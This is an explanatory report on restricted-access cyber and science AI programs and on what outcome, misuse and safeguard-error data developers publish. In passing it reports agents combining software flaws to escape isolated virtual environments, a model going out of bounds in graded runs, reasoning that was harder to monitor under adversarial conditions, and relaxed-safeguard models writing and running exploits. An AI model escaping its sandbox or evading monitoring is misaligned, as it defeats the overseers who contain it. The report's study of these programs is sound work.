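# Do restricted-access AI programs publish their results?

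## What is a restricted-access AI program, and what could it report?

In a restricted-access AI program, a developer gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has selected. Many of these programs concern cybersecurity, where the same skill serves defense and attack, and the wording of a request often does not show which the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may be patching the code or preparing to exploit it. Some developers therefore check the person as well as the request.

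When access to a model is restricted, the developer holds most of the information about what the model does in use. Everyone else depends on what the developer, its customers, outside testers and governments choose or are required to publish.

### How a model reaches its users

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) summarize earlier work by Irene Solaiman, who described model release as a gradient from fully closed, through staged release and hosted access, to downloadable weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and full openness. Restricted-access programs normally use hosted access, in which the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner, and selected users send it requests. The developer can monitor and limit use of a hosted model, update its safeguards and revoke access, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Hosting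 also leaves records that any report on outcomes would draw on.

In the most closed arrangement, only the developer uses the model. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit software flaws, on its own systems. Outsiders learned from OpenAI that agents running on GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models had combined flaws to escape isolated virtual environments (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026).

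Under general release, anyone who accepts the terms (and usually pays) can use the model. GPT-6 Astra is an example. OpenAI (2026) calls it the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed and rates it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. So capability alone does not decide whether a model goes to everyone. Ordinary users get Astra with standard safeguards, while OpenAI restricts access to the version that refuses fewer requests.

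Three kinds of program between these two extremes matter here. *Trusted access* admits users after checking their identity and purpose, often in tiers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is the example discussed below. *Early access* lets chosen customers or testers use a model before a planned wider release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, the predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, to a group of trusted customers before releasing it more widely on August 10, 2026, though only to approved security organizations. A *limited release* goes only to a small set of organizations, with no wider release promised or dated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber this way on November 5, 2026, to selected customers. Help Net Security reports a plan to extend it to the rest of the program but gives no date. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave the model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners, is also a limited release.

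The categories overlap. GPT-6 Cyber is a limited release inside a trusted access program, so even a customer who is a member in good standing may not have access to it.

### From application to revocation: Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened the program as a pilot in February 2026. In June, OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* still listed three levels of access built around the model GPT-5.5. In August, the company reorganized the program into two tiers under the product name Daybreak (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red covers authorized attack work, such as building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The terms change often, so the details below are as of November 2026 unless another date appears.

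Individuals apply on a web page, enterprises apply inside the product, and governments apply through a separate channel. OpenAI asks organizations for their details, a contact person, their relationship with OpenAI and how they plan to use the program. The person who signs the form attests that the answers are accurate and promises to report changes. A false answer is a material breach of contract. The applications create a dated record of who wanted access and why, including applicants OpenAI later rejects.

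The next step is the identity check. To begin it, individuals must be adults and have a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key. For organizations, OpenAI checks the identity of the person who submits the form and some basic business information. This step produces passes, failures and repeat attempts, and presumably a reason for each failure. OpenAI does not tell rejected applicants the reason, and says its support staff can neither override a decision nor give details about the checks behind it.

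Reviewers then decide on a tier based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few hold Red by exception. Red goes to approved businesses, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. The data from this step are the decision, its date, the tier and the models that come with it.

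Approval reduces refusals by relaxing both the automated filters around the model and the model's trained tendency to decline requests. OpenAI illustrated this in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. GPT-5.5 with default settings refused. The same model under trusted access wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it and broke into the test server.

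The size of the change depends heavily on the task. OpenAI built an internal test of advanced attack requests and counted how often each model complied:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters but not the model's own tendency to refuse, so it makes almost no difference on these requests. By the end of November, the effect also varied by model. Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduced them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

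On current models, the relaxed mode is off until an approved user turns it on for a request, so OpenAI should be able to separate relaxed requests from ordinary ones in its logs. Most of the rates discussed below need the number of relaxed requests as their denominator.

Monitoring continues after approval. Classifiers (programs that sort requests by risk) look for signs of abuse, and OpenAI may block a request, slow it down or reroute it to another model. Each intervention can leave a log entry. Members who think a block was wrong can send the request's ID to support, which adds a record of complaints. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests. They must set up a separate safeguard, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may have less data to count for these customers.

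Finally, OpenAI can suspend or end access whenever it considers this necessary for safety or security. Members can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as letting a plan lapse or removing their last security key, and must then reapply with no guarantee of approval. The program could therefore report how many members lost access, when and why. The reasons matter most, because a total that mixes removed security keys with attempted break-ins would be useless as a measure of misuse.

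### Five kinds of reportable information

A program could publish more than outcome data, which cover who got access, what they used the model for and what happened afterward. The table lists five kinds of information and one useful statistic for each.

| Kind of information | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Simulated attacks the model completed | All attempts, including failed and aborted ones |
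| Admissions and refusals | Applications approved in a quarter | All applications decided in that quarter |
| Use and benefits | Flaws fixed within 90 days of the report to the maintainer | All flaws reported to maintainers at least 90 days ago |
| Misuse and incidents | Accounts with confirmed misuse | All accounts that used the relaxed mode in the same period |
| Error rates of safeguards and vetting | Legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked | All legitimate requests in a random sample reviewed by people |

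Evaluation results are the most familiar kind of finding a program could report. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulated attack in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI gives the number of attempts and not just a percentage, readers can calculate the uncertainty. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 40% to about 90% for Sol and from about 6% to about 51% for GPT-5.5. The newer model is probably better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

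Developers can easily publish the number of applicants they admit without publishing how many applied. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was scaling the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures show the program's size. Readers would also need the number of applicants, split by type, to judge how strict admission is and whether the program treats a freelance researcher like a bank.

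Benefits are hard to count because "found a vulnerability" can mean several things. In its coverage of the GPT-6 Cyber launch, Help Net Security writes that OpenAI's researchers developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) repeats that figure from one outlet, but also cites another outlet's account of patches covering 948 "potential issues". It also relays a report that the owners had patched everything, whereas Help Net Security says Mozilla released fixes for "many" of the 81 Firefox flaws. Specifying whether each flaw was suspected, confirmed, reported or repaired would remove the ambiguity. These results also come from OpenAI's own use of the model, so customers' results need a separate count.

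An incident is an event in which a model, its users or a security failure caused or nearly caused harm or unauthorized action. Reports should count near misses because they occur more often than disasters and show where controls are weak. A misuse rate includes only the misuse that someone noticed, so a low rate can result from honest users or from weak monitoring. A developer that reports a misuse rate should also explain how thoroughly it looked for misuse.

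That is one reason to want error rates too. Safeguards can block legitimate work or let abuse through, and vetting can err in the same two directions. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI says it expects its measures to affect a "very small portion" of traffic, which is not a rate. OpenAI has also acknowledged that a technical fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask the holders to reapply. The share of all individual Blue accounts at the time that lost access would show how large that error was. User complaints point to possible errors in the other direction. In a forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant describes passing the document check and then being refused without explanation. This complaint alone cannot establish a fault, because the applicant may have been ineligible for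 another reason, and only OpenAI has the data to tell.

### Three audiences

Whether a developer has "reported" something depends on whom it told. The public includes researchers and journalists without access, and everyone who runs the software that these models examine. A government agency can be a customer (OpenAI has separate terms for government users), a tester of models or a regulator. As a tester or regulator, it may see confidential material that it cannot pass on.

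*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes OpenAI's program partners as customers and the security companies that build the models into their own products. A partner sees its own results and refusals but has no obvious way to learn whether other members have the same experience. The contract requires customers to notify OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorized use of their access, so OpenAI may know of incidents that no other party can count.

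One finding can reach these audiences at different times and in different detail. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the standard practice for software flaws, the finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a set period, commonly 90 days. Many published flaws receive a CVE, an entry with a unique number in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. Google issued a fix under CVE-2026-15903, and OpenAI could then explain publicly how the attack worked. OpenAI's announcement of this work also mentions over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" but doesn't name the kernel. Withholding the name is responsible for flaws that are still unfixed, but it means the public cannot yet check the count.

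### Why restriction removes the usual outside check

When a company releases a model to everyone, skeptics can rerun a benchmark, vary the prompts and publish what they get, so a developer that exaggerates runs some risk of embarrassment. Outsiders can't check a restricted model this way. Someone with an ordinary account could at least try requests similar to those in the test on standard GPT-5.6 Sol, but not on GPT-5.6-Cyber, for which the table above reports a 95.0% completion rate. Even an approved customer would have to design its own test, because the one used is internal. The contract also limits use to the customer's own personnel and approved security purposes, and forbids sharing access with third parties, such as academic researchers, without OpenAI's written consent.

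General release doesn't allow a complete check of a model either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a commercial model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits can keep testers from collecting enough results. People who test the public version of Astra therefore learn more about its safeguards than about the underlying model.

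One thing that partly fills the gap is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI calls its GPT-5.6 system card a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's risks before deployment. A developer may publish the card with the model, as with GPT-6 Cyber, or later, as OpenAI promised for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Because the developer writes the card, it organizes the evidence but is not independent confirmation of it.

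Outside evaluators, which are independent organizations that test a developer's models or examine its practices, come closer to replication. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable access to the same model lets evaluators repeat a test and keeps the developer from showing only its best runs. Better access should also make testers less likely to miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. These benefits depend on the access evaluators get. Many can only send requests and read the answers, without seeing the model's internals. They also have little time. For example, two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

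Repaired flaws are a different sort of evidence because people can check them without access to the model. A maintainer can reproduce the flaw, and other experts can study the fix once the details are public. These checks are good evidence that a particular finding was real, but they don't show how many false alarms the model raised or how many serious flaws it missed.

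## What have restricted-access programs published so far?

OpenAI restricted access to models years before it opened Trusted Access for Cyber. Its restricted releases of the text model GPT-2 in 2019 and the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 led to public reports on what people did with the models. Those reports are examples of what the programs of 2026 could publish.

### Two early cases: GPT-2 and DALL·E 2

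In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it shared unreleased versions with four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

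Solaiman and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Cornell and Middlebury, described GPT-2's release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). The Cornell group asked people how credible they found text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07, so the last increase in size added little credibility. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone.

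OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it had limited means of detecting any because anyone could download the smaller versions and run them where OpenAI couldn't monitor them.

OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers, so it could track how people used it. It opened a preview to a limited number of users in April 2022 and published an update on May 18. By then, users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% as possible violations of its content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible for the confirmed violations.

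Confirmed violations made up less than about 0.015% of the images that users downloaded or shared. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, that would mean about 450 confirmed violations at most. Reviewers did not confirm roughly 70% of the filter's flags. Although confirmed flags can't show how many violations the filter missed, the update covers use, misuse and safeguard errors in a few lines.

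### OpenAI's cyber program

OpenAI announced much about Trusted Access for Cyber before anyone had used it. At the February 2026 launch, it committed $10 million in API credits (prepaid use of its models). In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organizations, including Bank of America, Cisco and NVIDIA, along with the first four recipients of the credits. OpenAI wrote in it that it wanted participants to share what they discover. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) displayed the logos of 28 companies and listed partnerships with six national governments and with European Union institutions. By November, the subsidies had grown to a $1 billion program for government agencies and essential services, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

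Testimonials are the main source on what customers later did with their access. The most concrete comes from Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, whom OpenAI quoted in August. He said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He did not name the work, so outsiders cannot tell how typical it was. Other customers spoke about the future. In May, OpenAI quoted an Intel manager who looked forward to working with the company, and in August it quoted a Cisco executive who was still exploring how to integrate the models. Neither post gives the number of flaws that customers found or fixed. In the May post, OpenAI does promise a technical account of early tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber helped validate serious vulnerabilities.

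#### Large counts from a neighboring product

OpenAI reports its largest benefits for Codex Security, a tool that scans code and proposes repairs. In April, OpenAI said the tool had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI reported in a later post that by June the tool had scanned over 30,000 codebases, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. A graphic in that post shows only the larger number and doesn't mention that software made the judgment.

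Neither total measures the results of trusted access. Codex Security has its own users, and OpenAI does not say how many of them also belonged to the restricted program. The June post also omits the total number of findings, so readers can't estimate how often the tool raises false alarms.

False alarms matter because somebody has to read them. *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding software flaws, paused one of them in March because maintainers could not keep up with AI-assisted reports. OpenAI responded with Patch the Planet, in which security researchers check each finding and patch before it reaches a maintainer. The first sprint covered several open-source projects in five days, and OpenAI reported hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches.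 The merged patches are the better measure of benefit because a maintainer has accepted each one, but OpenAI gave only rough numbers.

#### Findings from OpenAI's own researchers

The discoveries described in the most detail come from OpenAI's staff. Besides the Chrome and kernel flaws, OpenAI reported in August that its researchers had found at least five vulnerabilities in a mobile operating system and three critical ones in a database. It did not name either product while repairs were under way.

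The November figures for GPT-6 Cyber are easier to interpret. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that 588 of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities for which researchers built exploits were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, so they show that the model helps build working attacks, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to maintainers and proposed patches, but its article doesn't make clear whether these 304 are among the 588.

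The Vanguard USA cites a cost of $1.2 million for the Linux work. If that covers all 948 vulnerabilities, the average was about $1,270 per vulnerability. Defenders can use this figure to budget for similar work and to estimate roughly what an attacker with the same model would have to spend.

The results have some outside confirmation. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity. Its security team also uses GPT-6 Cyber, but Mozilla has good reason to rate flaws in its own browser accurately. International Business Times Australia describes independent verification of the other results as limited.

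#### Admissions, refusals and misuse

OpenAI has said much less about the people it admitted or turned away. Seven posts it published about the program between February 5 and August 10 include no figures for applications, rejections, suspended accounts or confirmed cases of misuse. OpenAI has also been vague about the number of members. In April it planned for "thousands" of individuals, and in November it said that "thousands" of professionals took part, which doesn't show whether membership grew or shrank in between.

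Evidence on refusals comes from complaints and from OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests. OpenAI acknowledged that the previous model had persistently refused researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates for defenders across the leading developers' models. The Vanguard USA reports that in November some researchers still objected that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. This evidence doesn't show how often the safeguards block legitimate work in practice, because the test measures compliance with requests that OpenAI wrote, and people who get the help they want rarely complain.

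OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to use its models for harm. The increase could come from more attackers, more users or better detection. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the number of active accounts would help separate these explanations. OpenAI published that kind of rate for DALL·E 2 within six weeks of opening its preview.

### Test results are plentiful but hard to compare

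OpenAI has published many scores for its cyber models, including some that favor the cheaper general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, over the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol scored higher on a test of finding flaws and reporting them well, which OpenAI attributed to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best in the standard setting of a test in which a model must build a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine. These results can help customers decide whether to apply for Daybreak Red, because Blue already includes Sol.

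Comparisons across announcements are less reliable because scores with the same benchmark name can come from different versions of the test. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. In June, OpenAI reported a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, it said the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had outperformed that model on ExploitGym. But in November, International Business Times Australia gave a lower score, 32.1%, for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber. A footnote in OpenAI's August post says the company had moved to a new internal version of ExploitGym, which probably explains the discrepancy.

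OpenAI's publications on the restricted cyber features of GPT-6 Astra also emphasize testing. Well before releasing the model, OpenAI published a warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Dated August 7, it reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In its later safety overview, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and explained that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out new attacks on them without a human directing it at every stage.

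OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the launch on September 3. Six days later, it expanded the discussion of its own tests' limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card includes a log of later changes, so readers who relied on the first version can see that the text changed and when.

Some of the card's results are unfavorable. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). These findings cover the model before release, so they don't show what approved defenders did with it afterward. Shao reports that in November OpenAI offered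 Astra to more organizations and individual researchers for defensive work through Daybreak Blue. This gave OpenAI a larger group of users whose experience it could describe.

### Google's Fairwind Program and Gemini 4 Argon

Google runs a comparable program called Fairwind. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced it on September 2 as a limited-access program for governments and trusted partners. Members first received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model, and a tool for repairing code. More than 650 partners take part, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence*. They must limit use to their own security teams and protect accounts with measures such as multi-factor authentication. A partner can be an entire government agency, so the partner count is hard to compare with OpenAI's "thousands"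 of professionals.

Google's early evidence consisted of tests and forecasts. Its model succeeded more than 70% of the time on an internal test of vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages. On CWE-Bench, a test of fixing security flaws, it solved 47.2% of tasks on the first try, against 47.8% for a leading general model, but Google argued that its model costs much less to run. Google also predicted that Fairwind could cut repair times from weeks to minutes, though partners have not yet reported actual repair times.

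On September 30 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which went first to Fairwind defenders, in a version without cyber guardrails. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) describes one result from real use, in a program where Wiz, a security company Google agreed to buy in 2025, scans critical public infrastructure for free. Google says Argon found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world, and that earlier frontier models had missed it. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. Google did not name the software or say whether the flaw had been fixed, so patients and hospitals could not tell from the announcement whether it affected them.

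Google could have said whether a patch existed, even if the flaw was still open and the name had to stay secret. It gave more measurable results for Argon's work on Google's own systems, where the model freed more than 300 tebibytes of data center memory. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on October 13, describes Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

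### Life sciences and academic access

Developers also select users in science. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives specialized access to eligible life-science organizations. Lavinda (2026) analyzed the program's public terms, among others, in *After the Award*, a study of academic access to AI.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, saved the public pages of 15 programs on September 19, 2026. Ten met her criteria, which required a program to offer advanced models or computing power suitable for AI, name academic or nonprofit researchers as eligible, publish its terms, and either accept applications or have a future round. Six of the ten belonged to AI developers. Most provide credits or seats rather than a less restricted model, so they are restricted-access programs only in a loose sense.

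An AI-assisted process then coded the saved pages twice against the same ten-part scheme, and neither pass had access to the other's results. Both passes found explicit eligibility rules in nine programs, and both found that the same seven programs gave no measure of use or outcomes. Lavinda did not count the number of awards as an outcome. The results differed more on interpretive matters, such as who is liable for added participants, and Lavinda reports a range for these.

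Of the three exceptions, only OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers was run by a developer, and its figures described the use of ChatGPT in science generally, not by the program's members. The University of Toronto and a Connecticut consortium ran the other two. So none of the six developer-run programs had a measure of what its own recipients did. For Anthropic's life-science program, one pass found no metric and the other found only a measure of how much access had been granted. Under the program's terms, access normally lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk access.

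The study covers only ten sets of terms, and a developer could publish outcomes in a later report that its application page doesn't mention. Still, developers will probably find it harder to report results later if they neither ask recipients for them nor name a measure in advance.

Lavinda also describes her own award, a 25-seat workspace. She asked her university for permission to use it with supervised students, and after 18 days she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single, self-reported case, but it shows how a developer could count an award as access before the planned research has begun. She proposes that programs publish the share of awards that reach first use, how long that takes, and the share still active after a fixed period such as 90 days.

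### The published record by type of information

The table shows what the programs announced and what they later reported, as of November 2026. A dash means that the announcements, articles and study discussed above don't include that information, though it may exist elsewhere. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber program, has published enough figures to need a separate discussion.

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI: Astra's restricted cyber features | Google: Fairwind and Argon | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification |
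|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | Credits, named participants, eligibility | Early testing through Daybreak Blue | Eligibility, security conditions | Eligibility, length of access |
| **Evaluation results** | Many scores, some unfavorable | Detailed system card with a change log | Scores, many from internal tests | — |
| **Admissions and refusals** | "Thousands" of members | — | More than 650 partners | Coders disagree on whether a measure exists |
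| **Use and benefits** | Testimonials; flaws that OpenAI's own staff found | — | One flaw in unnamed hospital software | No measure in public terms |
| **Misuse and incidents** | A statement that attempts are rising | — | — | — |
| **Error rates of safeguards and vetting** | Completion rates on one internal test | — | — | — |

The evaluation row is the fullest, and developers can fill it without customers' help. They can also report admissions and suspensions on their own, since they make those decisions. But they depend on customers for benefit figures, and a bank that repairs its own software may never tell OpenAI how many flaws it fixed. Developers therefore have less excuse for leaving out admission figures than benefit figures.

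### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader survey of AI companies found a similar imbalance before most of these programs existed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their flagship models. Its indicators cover the resources behind a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use, and the 2025 edition added some on usage data and monitoring. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of adequate disclosure.

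The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six that did not, including Anthropic, it gathered the information itself. AI agents helped search, and people checked the results. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can reflect a company's unwillingness to fill in a long questionnaire as well as secrecy about its models.

IBM came first with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of that fall may come from the new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But Wan and colleagues also found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing an item it previously disclosed.

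The most opaque subjects included how models are used after release, the effects of that use, training data and computing power. Companies disclosed evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. The index covers flagship models and not restricted programs, so it can't show whether restricting access makes disclosure worse. However, its findings indicate that companies report poorly on use even for models anyone can buy.

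### Achievements of models nobody outside can use

Developers sometimes publish results from a model before releasing it at all. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Outsiders can test these results without using the model, as they can with a repaired software flaw. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

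Correct proofs show that the model can produce them, perhaps with human help, but not how often it succeeds. To judge that, readers need to know how many problems it attempted, how many wrong proofs it produced and how much human selection went into the published results. A model that solved 722 problems out of 1,000 would be very different from one that solved 722 out of 100,000, even if the manuscripts were identical.

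OpenAI's August post on GPT-5.6-Cyber describes successes in more detail than failures. For the Chrome flaw, it provides a CVE number, an explanation of the programming error and a diagram of the attack. OpenAI also says it used the model to study "selected software projects", but it doesn't say how many, how it chose them or how many suspected flaws were false alarms, so readers can't work out a success rate.

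Failures in controlled tests are better reported than failures in searches of real software. According to International Business Times Australia, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without its deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI can produce such figures because it decides in advance what counts as a run and what counts as a failure. It could produce similar figures for a search of real software by recording every project it scans and every suspected flaw its researchers reject.

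## How far can the published results of Project Glasswing be checked?

In Project Glasswing, selected organizations use Anthropic's Claude Mythos models to find and repair software flaws. As part of the project, Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Its record of these scans counts suspected flaws at each stage from discovery to repair, so readers can work out how many were false alarms. For flaws that partners found in their own software, however, Anthropic collected figures in a survey and has released mainly totals. Mixing the two sets of figures gives a badly wrong fix rate for the program.

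### From launch to merger

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement of April 7, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organizations, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixes and improvements it could disclose.

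That set a deadline of July 6. Anthropic published its first results on May 22, the 45th day, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It met the deadline but kept some parts of the promise better than others. The update describes lessons learned and gives patch counts for open-source software. For partners' software, it gives examples, such as 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed in Firefox 150, but no total number of fixes. A partial total came in October, three months after the deadline.

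Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) announced about 150 more partner organizations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name them, so outsiders could not easily ask them about their results.

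In August, Anthropic offered the abilities of Mythos 5 through Claude Security, its code-scanning product, without giving users the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes this step and a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security.

On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had originally given vetted security teams the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes the merged program's three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access adds authorized attack testing and is open only to organizations. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of systems such as power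 grids and flight software. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into it.

Anthropic published a test of its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, which simulates attacks with several stages. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. The test didn't measure how often the tiers block the defensive work they are supposed to allow.

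### How Anthropic projected 3,900 serious flaws

By May 22, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and found 23,019 "candidates", its term for suspected flaws that no one has checked yet. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

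Anthropic then projected how many serious flaws the model had already found:

- 1,094 ÷ 1,752 = 62.4%
- 62.4% × 6,202 ≈ 3,870, which Anthropic gives as "nearly 3,900"

This calculation assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates would be confirmed at the same rate as the reviewed ones. The projection consists of 1,094 flaws reviewers had confirmed and about 2,780 expected among the unreviewed candidates.

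The update doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the 1,752 candidates for review. If it picked them at random, the margin of error would be about 120 flaws in either direction. But reviewers may have started with the clearest or most alarming cases. If the remaining candidates held up half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

The share of reviewed findings that proved real, across all severities, rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, so the first batch doesn't seem to have been unusually good. But the projection also depends on how many of the remaining flaws are serious, which the overall rate doesn't measure.

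The total could also be too low if some of the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low turn out to be serious, or too high if some candidates describe the same flaw. Anthropic later found many such duplicates among its reports.

### Counting fixes in the public ledger

Anthropic (2026) publishes its open-source totals on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. Each ledger entry starts as a date and a cryptographic hash, which readers can use to check the details once Anthropic publishes them. Once the software's maintainer has the report, Anthropic adds the finding's status and severity. It names the project only when the disclosure window closes.

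Anthropic replaces the dashboard's totals at each update, so copies made by other people are useful for checking earlier figures. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May 22 figures on a public security mailing list the next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them.

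The most persistent outside check comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security vendor. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that choosing the right flaws matters more than finding many. But Garrity works largely from public records and keeps his list of CVEs in an open repository, so others can check his work.

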